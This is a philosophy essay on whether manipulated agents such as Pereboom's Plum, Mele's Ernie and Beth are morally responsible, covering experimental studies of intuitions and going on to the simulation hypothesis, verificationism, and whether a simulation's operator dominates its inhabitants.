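Most people who hear the story of the button think that Plum is not responsible. Pereboom then argues from that case to the last:

1. Plum is not free or morally responsible in Case 1.
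2. No difference between any case and the next can explain why Plum would be responsible in the later one but not in the earlier one.
3. Therefore Plum is not free or morally responsible in Case 4.

Pereboom argues that if determinism is true, everyone is in the position of Plum in Case 4, so compatibilism is false. He thinks Plum is not responsible in any of the cases because causes beyond his control determined his decision. A compatibilist might object that Plum is excused in Case 1 because of the neuroscientists. Pereboom replies that Plum would still not be responsible if they were replaced by a machine that came into existence by chance and had no designer.

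### Ernie and the goddess

Alfred Mele's zygote argument rests on a single comparison. In Mele's story, as quoted in *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011), the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws and exact state of her deterministic universe that a zygote with a particular structure, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She makes the zygote. The man, Ernie, grows up healthy, thoughtful and self-controlled. Thirty years later he considers what to do, judges one action best, and does it, as Diana planned.

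Mele states the argument roughly as follows:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. For purposes of freedom and responsibility, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

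To support the second premise, Mele describes another deterministic universe in which an identical zygote forms in Mary in the usual way. This Ernie lives exactly the same life as the first. Neither Ernie had any say over what caused his zygote, what the rest of the universe was like, or what its laws were, so it is hard to see why only one of them would be free.

Kearns objects to the word "because" in the first premise. If Diana's plan and determinism together make Ernie unfree, ordinary people in a deterministic universe are in a different position, since nobody planned their lives. If determinism alone makes him unfree, the premise assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. If Diana's plan alone makes him unfree, he should also be unfree in a universe without determinism. Kearns imagines one in which Ernie might collapse at any moment but never does. Mele's comparison of the two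 universes no longer helps there, because it relied on determinism.

An incompatibilist could drop "because" from the argument and treat our reaction to Ernie as evidence that he is not free, leaving the explanation for later. The argument would then be only as strong as that reaction. Only the beginning of Ernie's life is strange, and Mele remains undecided between compatibilism and incompatibilism.

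### Ann and Beth

Diana gave Ernie the only values he ever had, but in another of Mele's stories, from 1995, someone replaces values that a person already holds. Ann is a philosopher who works all day every day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy. Beth's dean wants her to produce more, so he has brainwashers study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values overnight. The next day Beth is as devoted to her work as Ann, and when she reflects on her values, she fully approves of them.

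*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019) describes Beth, a student whose professor wants her to give up her hobbies and friends. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays at home. Her surprise is a clue that something has happened, because her memories no longer match her desires. Anna had no such clue because her taste changed too slowly.

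Beth now has the same desires as Ann, the same attitude to those desires, and the same ability to respond to reasons. A theory based only on these facts must therefore treat the two women alike. Yet only Ann seems to be acting on her own values. If so, the difference must lie in how they got those values. Even a perfect record of both minds today might not reveal whose values somebody had installed.

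Mele thinks that whether a person's values are their own depends on how they acquired them, and Frankfurt thinks it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares having values of one's own, on Mele's view, to having a sunburn, since a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. On Frankfurt's view, it is like having a shape, which doesn't depend on how the object got it.

Mele later told a similar story about murder. Chuck, who once had mixed feelings about cruelty, deliberately trained himself to enjoy it wholeheartedly, and he now kills. Sally is an exceptionally kind person until psychologists erase her values while she sleeps and replace them with Chuck's. She wakes wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that this fits everything she now cares about, and does it. Many people would hold only Chuck responsible, although he and Sally kill with much the same motives.

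### Historical conditions and ordinary upbringing

A historical condition can explain the difference between Ann and Beth. Mele's condition only rules out certain ways of acquiring values. A person does not act autonomously on values she cannot shed if she acquired them in a way that bypassed her ability to assess them critically. Ann had years to question her values, while the brainwashers gave Beth no chance to consider the ones they were installing.

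John Christman suggested in 1991 that a desire's autonomy depends on the person's attitude to how it developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. She must also have been able to reflect without interference, and she must not be deceiving herself. In later work, he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history.

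Christman's approach takes the target's own view seriously, which is attractive in Anna's case. She might watch a film of her year in the cafeteria and not mind. But in Beth's case the test's result depends on when we ask her. She would have been horrified before the brainwashing but may be grateful after it, especially if the brainwashers also installed gratitude. Christman can reply that the brainwashers interfered with her reflection. However, someone would have to know what they did to establish this, because her reflection may seem normal.

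Fischer and Ravizza set a more demanding condition, that people take responsibility for the processes that lead them to act. People do this by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them, and they must reach this view in an appropriate way. Beth never did this for the process that now guides her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a sufficiently thorough manipulator could also cause people to take responsibility. Another objection is that people could escape responsibility by refusing to see themselves in this way.

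Ordinary upbringing is a problem for all these accounts. Children acquire loyalties, fears and ideas of right and wrong before they can assess any of them. If bypassing a person's critical capacities always disqualifies a value, many of our deepest values are disqualified. We could say that upbringing bypasses nothing because small children don't yet have those capacities, but then a manipulator who starts early enough doesn't bypass anything either.

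Ishtiyaque Haji tries to separate good upbringing from bad. He describes a child whose parents beat her until she is sweet to everyone. Her sweetness isn't authentic, because the training stunted her ability to assess her values and act against them. A better upbringing would have developed that ability. This seems right about the child, but Pereboom's programmers could give Plum selfish values and also make him very good at reflecting on them.

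The same problem arises in real life. In 1987, Gary Watson discussed Robert Alton Harris, who had callously murdered two boys. Newspaper reports described Harris's childhood of abuse and cruelty and his later years in youth detention and prison. Watson thought this history gave people reason to feel ambivalent about blaming Harris, though he did not claim that it had made Harris unable to act responsibly.

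A historical condition is more plausible if owning a value is a matter of degree. Adults cannot set aside all their values at once, but they can use some to question others. A value that has survived years of questioning is more a person's own than one acquired last night. On this view, Ann still differs from Beth, and nobody needs to have chosen her values from nothing. The drawback is that it leaves no sharp line between education and manipulation.

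### Bypassing and other people's plans

In a soft-line reply, a compatibilist accepts that manipulated people are not responsible but argues that they differ from ordinary people in a deterministic world. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) divides most such replies into two families. Supporters of bypassing views, including Mele, think the manipulated person loses responsibility because her new values bypassed her control over her own mind, while supporters of manipulator-focused views think the reason is that she was subject to another agent's will.

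Both views excuse Sally, but they disagree about Natalie. She was as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm changed her values overnight, and the next day she killed her neighbour. A bypassing view excuses her for the same reason as Sally, but a manipulator-focused view gives no reason to excuse her, because nobody planned what happened. A manipulator-focused view does excuse Ernie, because he carried out Diana's plan. A bypassing view gives no reason to excuse him, because Diana had finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

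Gideon Yaffe explains why another agent's plan might matter to freedom. He imagines a ruler who shuts a child in a dark room for years to make him docile, and another child who suffers the same confinement by bad luck. If the unlucky child starts to become rebellious, nothing will reverse the change, whereas the ruler will correct any change he doesn't want in his prisoner. Yaffe concludes that the ruler's prisoner has fewer lives open to him.

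De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally's manipulators could die as soon as they finished. They could no longer correct her, yet she would seem no more responsible. Manipulators' readiness to intervene may not remove responsibility either. In a type of example from Frankfurt, a neuroscientist will step in if a man doesn't make a certain choice, but the man makes it on his own. Many people think he is responsible even though he has no alternative.

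Natalie's case favours the bypassing view, because it is hard to believe that she would be less responsible if someone had caused the storm. Xiaofei Liu has argued that cases in which a natural force alters someone favour the manipulator-focused view, but De Marco replies that they give supporters of the bypassing view no reason to abandon it. Whether someone planned the change can still matter in another way, because Sally, unlike Natalie, has someone to accuse.

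These cases challenge libertarians as well as compatibilists. De Marco and Cyr discuss Paru, who receives the same treatment as Sally and dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Until the last moment, it is undetermined whether she will kill Peter, kill Pecker or fall unconscious. She kills Peter. If Paru is not responsible, then secretly installed values can threaten responsibility even when the agent's action is undetermined.

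### The causal-deviance reply

Buckareff argues that in Case 1, where the neuroscientists press the button, Plum does not even act intentionally. On a standard theory, an action is intentional only if the person's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that he could let go. The thought upsets him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but not in the right way, so he did not let go intentionally.

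The causal route can also go wrong by passing through another person. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and chooses to send his muscles the signals needed to carry them out. The man's body moves as he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist decided it should. Buckareff thinks the neuroscientists come between Plum and his decision in a similar way, and nobody does this in an ordinary deterministic world. If he is right, Case 1 differs from the other cases in a relevant way, and Pereboom's argument fails at its first step.

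The comparison isn't exact. Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes after the man has formed an intention, whereas the neuroscientists press the button before Plum starts to reason about what to do, so the reasoning that follows is at least arguably his own. Buckareff also allows that a device could interfere on its designer's behalf, but this would not cover Pereboom's machine, which has no designer.

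Even if the reply works, it helps little with cases of installed values. Buckareff limits it to direct manipulation, so Pereboom could start his argument from Case 2. Beth's brainwashers are gone by the time she thinks about the camping trip. Her decision is intentional, and the doubt is about the values behind it.

### Accepting that manipulated people can be responsible

In a hard-line reply, a compatibilist accepts that a manipulated person who meets the right conditions is responsible. Frankfurt took this position in 2002, writing that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character and that this person would then be responsible for acting on it. Circumstances beyond our control shape everyone, and Frankfurt thought it irrelevant whether other people had designed them. He had earlier made an exception for cases in which the manipulator keeps intruding on someone's mind rather than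 installing a stable character and leaving it alone.

Michael McKenna defends the hard line by reversing Pereboom's argument. He starts with Case 4, where Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world. Someone with an open mind about free will has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and so should remain undecided. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, she should also be undecided about the Plum in Case 1. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna considers a soft-line reply to Pereboom ill-advised. The usual worry is that whatever extra condition a compatibilist adds, an opponent can invent a manipulated person who meets it.

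McKenna's reversal shows that if there is no relevant difference between the two cases, a judgement about either one can be applied to the other. It does not prove that Plum is responsible in either case. People who are surer of their judgement about the button case than of their judgement about determinism will still side with Pereboom.

McKenna also compares manipulated people with new parents and religious converts, who sometimes report that their values changed radically in ways they did not foresee or control. We do not usually excuse what they do afterwards. But a parent's new values respond to a real child, and a convert may have found reasons to believe, whereas Beth's new love of philosophy did not come from discovering anything about it.

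Some hard-liners partly accept the intuition that something is wrong. McKenna suggested in 2004 that manipulated people may be fully responsible for their actions but responsible for fewer things overall, because they did not help form their own characters. Fischer thinks Plum is morally responsible in the first three cases but that the manipulation keeps him from being blameworthy. On either view, a person can be responsible for an action without deserving full blame or credit for the character behind it.

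### How people judge manipulated agents

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether other people share these intuitions. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) gave 240 people a story about Bill, who thinks calmly about killing Mrs White, kills her, and wholeheartedly approves of having done so. Half read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly raised him to want her dead. The others read that another family adopted Bill before Dr Z could begin, and that he came to hate Mrs White by chance. Only 36% of those who read that Dr Z raised Bill agreed that he killed her of his own free will, compared with 91% of the others.

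Sripada also found that people were less likely to call Bill free if they thought Dr Z had left him with false or limited information, or had turned him against his deeper self. In Sripada's statistical model, these judgements accounted for 82% of Dr Z's effect on whether people called Bill free. He concluded that most people excuse Bill for the killing because they think manipulation damaged his mind, not because they think he lacked ultimate control over what he became.

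That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. Participants may have decided that Bill wasn't free and then looked for something wrong with his mind. Bjornsson also notes in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that other researchers had criticised Sripada's use of this kind of model in earlier work. If Sripada is right, though, people may see little reason to excuse someone like Beth, whose mind works as well as it ever did.

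Other studies have looked at the manipulator. In an experiment by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015), people read about workers who attacked a village. Murray and Lombrozo's *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2016) reports that participants blamed the workers less if the government had intentionally manipulated them into attacking than if it had influenced them unintentionally or its plan had worked in a way it hadn't planned. Phillips told the Yale Daily News that the effect had to do with the agents' intentions and with how people reason about causes.

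Murray and Lombrozo separated a manipulator's intention from his method. In one of their stories, a tourist drops a pill from the top of a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes him desperate to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over a table to kill a man. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes the businessman, and he kills the man in the same way. They recruited 480 people to read versions of six such stories and rate causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame from 1 to 7. When the second agent, like the businessman, was a human who killed intentionally, his average rating was 3.5 after full manipulation and 5.7 after an accidental, nonhuman cause.

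In further experiments they changed one feature at a time. It made no significant difference to the second person's rating whether the first was human, acted intentionally, or foresaw what the second would do. The first person's method made a large difference. The second person's rating was 5.4 when the first intended the death and brought it about by altering the second's surroundings, but 3.6 when the first bypassed the second's normal thinking, as the drug does. Ratings for free will alone fell from 5.2 to 2.8.

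By this standard, Anna keeps most of her responsibility, because the manager rearranged her surroundings and did not implant a desire. But the stories described sudden killings, while Anna's taste changed slowly.

Murray and Lombrozo also describe a 2013 study in which Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases. People gave significantly different ratings of freedom, responsibility and blame in all four, although Pereboom sees no relevant difference between them. They also excused Plum less when a brain tumour replaced the manipulator. Pereboom therefore cannot claim that common opinion supports every step of his argument, though people's reactions don't show that the differences are justified.

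### From global to everyday manipulation

Many people will acquire a taste or a grudge through influence they did not notice, though most will never wake up with a murderer's values. Todd Long's 2014 essay on manipulation through information is one of the few attempts to connect these smaller changes with the arguments over Plum and Beth. Todd draws a distinction that helps explain why such attempts are rare. Writers on everyday manipulation mostly ask what it is to act manipulatively, which is a fault in how one treats other people. The neuroscientists who control Jones treat him more as an engineer treats a machine, and they need not have manipulative personalities.

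Todd also argued in 2011 that incompatibilists do not need to show that Ernie has no responsibility at all. They can argue that Ernie deserves less blame because of how Diana made him, that ordinary people in a deterministic world must then deserve less blame too, and that compatibilism is therefore false. De Marco and Cyr note that Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reject the last step, because a compatibilist can accept that determinism reduces blame without removing responsibility. Whoever is right, if manipulation can reduce blame without removing it, everyday influence may do so too.

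A small influence may reduce a person's responsibility very little. De Marco and Cyr discuss Mele's example of Carl, who has committed to giving up snacks for six months. He feels a few resistible urges to snack each day and occasionally gives in. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to add about one urge a day, and Carl gives in to these about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge was natural or induced. The induced urges bypass his judgement, but he is just as able to resist them as the natural ones.

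Anna differs from Carl, who still wants to avoid snacks and so has a reason to resist. Her preference changed, so she no longer has a reason to resist salad. But she also differs from Sally, because the manager left the rest of Anna's values alone, and she could use them to question her new taste.

Suppose Ravi shops for years at a store that gradually gives him a taste for expensive wine by methods he never notices. One month he buys wine with money he had promised to his sister. It would be strange to excuse him altogether, because he remembered the promise, cared about his sister, and could have kept the money. McKenna's suggestion fits him well. Ravi is responsible for breaking his promise, but less responsible for the taste that tempted him. The store may also be to blame without reducing Ravi's blame. Alex Kaiserman and Carolina Sartorio have both argued against treating responsibility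 as a fixed amount that people must divide between them.

We would judge Ravi differently if the store's influence had also weakened his concern for his sister, or persuaded him that promises to relatives do not matter. He would then have fewer values left to help him recognise that he was doing wrong, and he would begin to resemble Sally. How far a hidden influence excuses someone therefore depends on which of their values it leaves intact, as well as on how well it is hidden.

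Ravi's responsibility for the taste could also grow. If he learned what the store had done and decided to keep drinking expensive wine, he would be choosing a preference that the store had largely created. He can make that choice only if someone can discover the influence and tell him.

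## Control of a whole simulated world

Ravi could find out about the store because its staff and records belong to the same world as he does. People in a perfect simulation have no independent source to check, because its operator produces everything they perceive. Philosophers have mostly used worlds like this to ask whether we know anything about our surroundings. Such a world is also the most extreme case of hidden influence, because one party controls all the circumstances in which everyone else forms desires.

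### From Descartes's deceiver to the simulation argument

In 1641 René Descartes asked how he could know that God had not arranged for there to be no earth or heavens, while making everything appear exactly as it does now. He also wondered whether he might be wrong even when he added two and three, in a passage quoted in a Florida International University lecture supplement on the First Meditation. He then imagined an evil genius set on deceiving him. In the modern version, a scientist keeps a brain in a vat and feeds it electrical signals. In the film *The Matrix*, machines do something similar to most of humanity.

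These stories give no reason to think they are true. Nick Bostrom (2005) points out in *Why Make a Matrix?* that even if we cannot rule out the vat, we may still give it a negligible probability. In his simulation argument, first published in 2003, he assumes that science is broadly right about the world and considers what a much more advanced civilization could build. He estimates that one planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in a second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. Many philosophers believe that a detailed enough simulation of a brain would be conscious. If some civilizations ran many simulations of their own past, simulated people would soon outnumber the original ones.

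Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost every civilization at our stage goes extinct before it can build such simulations.
2. Almost no civilization that can build them is interested in doing so.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, in which case we probably do too.

He does not claim to know which. In 2005 he thought about 20% was a reasonable probability for the third. Harris (2024) reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that the philosopher David Chalmers later suggested roughly 25%. Both figures rest on guesses about what beings far more advanced than us would want.

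The operator could simulate only the details people observe, rather than every atom. A book would need only a look, a weight and a texture until someone put it under a microscope, and the operator could add the finer details then. If somebody noticed a fault, the operator could rewind a few seconds and run them again, or delete the memory. One man wrote to Bostrom that he could see flickering pixels in his bathroom mirror. Bostrom thought a fault in the man was far more likely than a fault in the simulation, since an operator can simulate a malfunctioning brain as easily as a healthy one.

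A person could be just as badly mistaken without anyone controlling them. Godfrey-Smith (2023) distinguishes scenarios with a hidden controller from Boltzmann brains, which are physical systems that arise spontaneously and probably don't last long. A Boltzmann brain might seem to remember a childhood that never took place, but nobody would have deceived it.

### What people inside could know

Chalmers (2024), in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that we cannot know that we are not in a simulation. Suppose a reliable authority announces that someone has secretly given a randomly chosen half of the world's population a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. A woman who hears this seems to see a cat. Chalmers thinks she should be only 50% confident that the cat exists, even if she was not drugged, because she cannot tell from her experience which half she is in. By the same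 reasoning, someone who knew that half of all people with experiences like hers were simulated should be 50% confident that she is simulated.

Some philosophers deny that the two halves have the same evidence. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) suggests that a person's evidence may include the objects she perceives. On this view, someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even though neither can tell the difference. Christopher Peacocke argues similarly that his seeing a cube is evidence that a cube is there. He also holds that simulations contain no real cubes, and concludes that he can know he isn't in a simulation. If they are right, the lucky woman has the cat itself as evidence and may be confident after all.

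Chalmers replies by imagining a zoo visitor who knows that nine out of ten zoo "zebras" are holograms that look exactly like real zebras. The visitor is standing in front of a real one. Even if the animal is part of his evidence, what he knows about zoos should leave him 90% confident that he is looking at a hologram. Most philosophers who count external objects as evidence accept that other information can override that evidence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio is an exception. She thinks the visitor might still know that he is seeing a zebra, but she agrees that it would be unreasonable of him to believe it.

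This seems right about the zebra and the cat, but it is less clear that the same reasoning covers simulations. The woman should be 50% confident because somebody picked people at random and gave each an even chance of getting the drug. Nobody chose at random who would be simulated. Bostrom therefore needs a further principle to get from the proportion of simulated people to the probability that a given person is one of them. The principle is roughly that if a certain fraction of people like you have some property, and you have no other relevant information, your confidence that you have it should equal that fraction.

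Weatherson argues that this principle is very hard to state in a form that is both true and useful. He imagines a perfectly rational woman, Rat, who knows that more than 90% of beings like her are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while rocking in a chair, drinking beer, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about the simulation argument. Hardly anyone else has ever had that experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had Rat's experience or a simulated person who has not. Almost no simulated people have had it, so almost all of them are sumans, which means that more than 85% of all beings like Rat are sumans.

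Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated or whether she is a suman. If she applies the principle to both properties, she should be at least 90% confident of the first and at least 85% confident of the second. She should then be at least 75% confident that she is both, because 90 plus 85 is 75 more than 100. But a simulated person is a suman only if she has not had the experience, so Rat would have to be at least 75% confident that she never stubbed her toe in that way, although she knows that she did.

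Anyone who uses the principle has to explain why it applies to being simulated and not to being a suman, and Weatherson argues that no purely formal rule can justify the difference. He concludes that Rat may reasonably remain confident that she is human. Teruji Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, warns against assuming that finding many simulations running would make it more likely that we are in one.

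The reasoning about the drug does apply to more ordinary influence. Suppose Anna reads a reliable report that researchers picked half of all student cafeterias at random and used their layouts to change what students like, leaving no trace. She cannot find out whether her cafeteria was one of them, but she should be about 50% confident that it was, and she can no longer assume that her taste for salad is her own. So someone who cannot detect an influence can still reasonably estimate how likely it is, as long as somebody outside can count the cases. In a perfect simulation, however, the operator also controls what people read about the number of cases.

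### Whether an undetectable difference is a difference

Someone might answer that if no test could ever reveal a difference, there isn't one. James Pryor writes in *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix* that he often hears this from his students, who say that if all their evidence points to a mountain, the mountain is there "for them". He traces the idea to verificationism, the view that facts cannot go beyond the evidence for them. In the public version, a fact exists only if somebody somewhere could verify it. In the personal version, which he thinks his students find more natural, something is a fact for a person only if that person could verify it.

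Pryor tests the personal version on Jeremy, a man who has spent his whole life in a pod connected to the Matrix. Jeremy believes that he works on the 40th floor of an office building and that sunlight comes into his office most mornings. There are no office buildings any more, and he has never seen the sun. Morpheus, who frees people from the Matrix, cannot help him, because Jeremy would not believe the truth if he heard it and would go insane and die if he saw it. A personal verificationist has to say it is a fact for Jeremy, and not only a belief, that he works on the 40th floor.

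If that were so, the machines could make a similar claim about history. They once fought a war against humanity and have removed every trace of it from the Matrix. They could say they are not deceiving anyone, because for the people in the pods there never was a war. Pryor expects most readers to find this a lie, like O'Brien's claim in George Orwell's *1984* that a photograph he has just burned never existed. He adds that one side presumably struck first in the war, even if nobody remembers which. He thinks these examples show that anyone who holds verificationism needs to give a careful argument, though he doesn't think they refute it.

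Jeremy's story is a problem only for the personal version. Morpheus can see the pod, so a public verificationist can agree that Jeremy is mistaken. A public verificationist can also accept that the operator of the simulated world changed what everyone likes for breakfast, since the operator can verify the change. They would have to deny it only if the operator died and the last record disappeared. It would then stop being true that anyone's tastes had ever changed, even though nothing happened to those people when the record disappeared. That is hard to believe, and it would mean that manipulators could undo their manipulation by destroying the records.

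### Wen's argument about responsibility

If there is a fact about whether an operator controls our world, it may matter to whether we are responsible for what we do. Z. Huey Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, turns this thought around and uses simulations to argue that manipulation does not excuse people:

1. If we are in a simulation, then someone is manipulating us.
2. Even if we are in a simulation, we have moral responsibilities.
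3. We are in a simulation.
4. Therefore manipulation is compatible with moral responsibility.

Wen hopes to break the deadlock between Pereboom and McKenna. Pereboom argues that the manipulated Plum isn't responsible, so no one in a deterministic world is. McKenna argues in the opposite direction, that ordinary people in a deterministic world may be responsible, so Plum may be too. Wen assumes the third premise for the sake of argument. A weaker premise would probably be enough, because a merely possible world in which people are both manipulated and responsible would show that manipulation and responsibility are compatible. Doubts about the simulation argument therefore don't refute Wen's argument.

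The case for the first premise is that simulation and global manipulation share a structure. To simulate a car crash, a programmer enters the car's speed and the friction of the road, and the crash follows from the rules without further input. The goddess Diana likewise makes a zygote and leaves the rest to the laws of nature and Ernie's own reasoning. In both cases, one party sets up an earlier state, and independent rules guarantee that another party will bring about a later one, apparently on their own. Wen infers that whatever excuses people in one case, or fails to excuse them, does the same in the other.

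Wen convincingly answers two objections. An operator outside the simulated world can still manipulate the people in it, since a game developer can log in to her own game and the Devil of the *Constantine* comics leads people to ruin from Hell. Good intentions don't rule out manipulation either. The neuroscientists who control Plum would still be manipulating him if their motives were kind.

Chalmers's more serious objection is that the neuroscientists want Plum to kill White, while an operator who simulates a world in which the Nazis won the war wants to see how it turns out and need not care about any particular person in it. Wen answers that philosophers who see no relevant difference between the manipulation stories cannot appeal to this contrast, because Diana doesn't implant a particular intention in Ernie either.

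That answer conflates implanting an intention with aiming at a particular result. Diana implants no intention in Ernie, but she made him to bring about one particular result. Wen's own comparison includes this difference, since the later state under manipulation is the target doing what the manipulator wants, while under simulation it is just the simulated event. Wen also grants in a footnote that simulation operators are often unsure what will happen.

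Imagine that Nadia lives in a simulation and lies to her sister about money. The operator might be an economist who started the simulation to study a fuel tax and does not know that Nadia exists. Or the operator might have tried a million starting points and kept one in which Nadia tells this lie. Or he might have paused the simulation last night and rewritten her values so that she no longer cares about honesty.

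The economist's simulation affects Nadia just as an ordinary deterministic universe would, except that somebody started it. An operator who selected a world because she would lie in it stands to her as Diana stands to Ernie, and one who rewrote her values has done to her what the psychologists did to Sally. Anyone who thinks it matters whether someone planned her choice or bypassed her judgement can hold Nadia responsible for her lie in the economist's simulation and still excuse her in the other two cases. Wen adds that every operator can edit people directly, which makes simulation resemble the button that controls Plum, but the economist has not used that power.

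The first of two arguments for the second premise is that operators have a reason to want responsible inhabitants. Wen argues that people work harder when they can take real credit for what they achieve, so someone who finds a cure for cancer will be more motivated if the achievement is truly hers. Even a malevolent operator who had paid for an expensive simulation would want its inhabitants to make an effort. But people who only believed that they deserved credit would work just as hard. An operator can instill that belief, but if manipulation removes responsibility, wanting people to be responsible won't restore it.

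Wen's other argument starts from the conditions in which we usually hold people responsible. People perform actions and live in a society whose members can resent or appreciate one another. A simulation can meet these conditions, so Wen thinks it highly likely that if there is responsibility in a physical world, there is responsibility in a simulated one. But Plum meets them too, since he is a person who has killed someone and his neighbours can resent it. Pereboom denies that this is enough to make Plum responsible, and he has no reason to accept that it is enough for a whole population.

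The second premise has some appeal even without either of its supports. If we learned that an economist had started our universe to study taxes, few of us would excuse every broken promise. That is a good reason to doubt that a designer's mere existence excuses people, but it isn't a reason to blame people whose values the designer rewrote overnight.

### False beliefs

Nadia may be as responsible as anyone and still have something to regret about where she lives, but only if she cares about things she never notices. Pryor has a test for whether people do. He offers his students $10 to let their friends secretly make fun of them. He would hypnotise them at once to forget the deal, and they would never find out about the teasing. At least 95% decline, so they evidently want more than untroubled experiences.

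Chalmers rejects the obvious objection that a simulated life consists of mistakes. He holds that a physical thing is whatever plays a certain role in a pattern of causes and effects. A mug, for example, is something that can hold tea and that people can drink from, and a simulated mug fits this description within its world. People in a simulation would therefore be right that there are mugs on the table, though wrong about what mugs are ultimately made of.

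Terry Horgan objects that a brain in a vat seems plainly mistaken about nearly everything around it. Chalmers compares this with the case of colour. Science showed that apples lack the simple, primitive redness they appear to have, but we still say, correctly, that apples are red. Pryor is sympathetic to part of this. Jeremy learned the words "eating steak" inside the Matrix, so perhaps they refer to something he really has done many times. Physicists in the Matrix would still be wrong about the laws of nature. Pryor thinks this would upset some of them, but he doubts it would trouble many other people.

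This defence doesn't cover the operator's change to the person's favourite breakfast. Suppose the old favourite was porridge and the new one is eggs. Even if the eggs are as real as Chalmers says, the belief "I have always liked eggs" is false, because it is about the person's past inside the simulation, when the favourite was porridge. Hidden changes of preference produce such false beliefs about a person's own past in simulated and unsimulated worlds alike.

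### Missing minds

It would be worse if the people around us had no minds. Grace Helton (2023), in *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*, notes that the account of mugs, on which a thing that does everything a mug does may be a mug, does not extend to friends, because a thing that behaves like a friend might feel nothing. She also gives two reasons an operator might build such a world. It could take less computing power to simulate a few conscious people and fill in the rest with convincing automata, and a scrupulous operator might not want to create billions of people, many of whom would suffer.

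Helton imagines God telling us that we know the minds of others but know nothing about things like atoms and shrubs. She thinks most people would be shocked at first and then curious, or even delighted. If God told us instead that we know about atoms and shrubs but not whether anyone else is conscious, we would be horrified. She concludes that for many people, knowledge of other minds matters so much to a meaningful life that other knowledge adds little or nothing to it, though other knowledge could make a large difference to a life that lacked knowledge of other minds.

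Chalmers accepts much of this, with two corrections. He thinks it matters more whether other people have minds than whether we know they do. If our friends are conscious but we believe it for bad reasons, we have lost very little. Pryor reaches a similar view by asking people to imagine planning a new life in a distant colony, knowing that he will erase their memories before they leave. Most people he knows would pay extra for real friends over perfect imitations, and put up with more cockroaches in their apartment to afford them, even though they could never tell the difference.

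The other correction is that even if most simulations contain only one conscious person, most conscious people may live elsewhere. Chalmers compares a single simulation of a billion conscious people with a million simulations that contain one each. A person picked at random from all of these is a thousand times more likely to have company than to be alone. These figures are only an illustration. If there were a trillion single-person simulations, which might take little computing power to run, a person picked at random would be a thousand times more likely to be alone than to have company.

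An operator who scripted a person's friends would also have an unusually good way to influence her. If Anna's friends were automata, the operator could have each of them admire her salads, and nobody in her world could notice the plan and tell her.

### Power that the operator never uses

Pryor thinks the worst thing about the Matrix is that its inhabitants are not in charge of their own lives. The machines have found that their energy farm runs best when the simulation resembles the end of the twentieth century, so they presumably reset it from time to time. Someone who wants to open a restaurant can succeed, but if she spends her life trying to change society, the next reset will undo whatever she achieved. If computer scientists came close to creating artificial intelligence, their projects would probably keep failing. Pryor calls this a lack of political freedom and points out that people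 mean the same thing by it inside the Matrix as outside. The inhabitants therefore lack what they themselves call freedom, even though they may have what they call steak.

Unlike Pryor's machines, which interfere a good deal, the economist who started Nadia's world never interferes, so it is less obvious what Nadia has to complain about. On Schwitzgebel's account in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024), everything she cares about would depend on events she can neither predict nor affect, such as whether the economist loses interest. He thinks a large, stable rock is a more dependable foundation. All the suffering in her world would also reflect someone's cruelty or callous disregard.

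The political philosopher Philip Pettit has an answer that doesn't depend on what the operator is likely to do. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he says that one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices more or less at will, whether or not they ever use it. Interfering means removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so. Misrepresenting an option includes deceiving people about it and manipulating how they understand it. In Pettit's example, an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions lets her say what she likes at election time, but she can speak only because the employer permits it. Pettit draws on a Roman tradition that regarded people as slaves even if their masters were indulgent.

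On this account the economist dominates everyone in Nadia's world, as long as he could change it whenever he wanted. They have their tastes in breakfast because he has left those tastes alone. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, so it doesn't matter that they are content or that they have never heard of him. Someone who later finds out that another person had such power over her learns that she had been less free than she thought.

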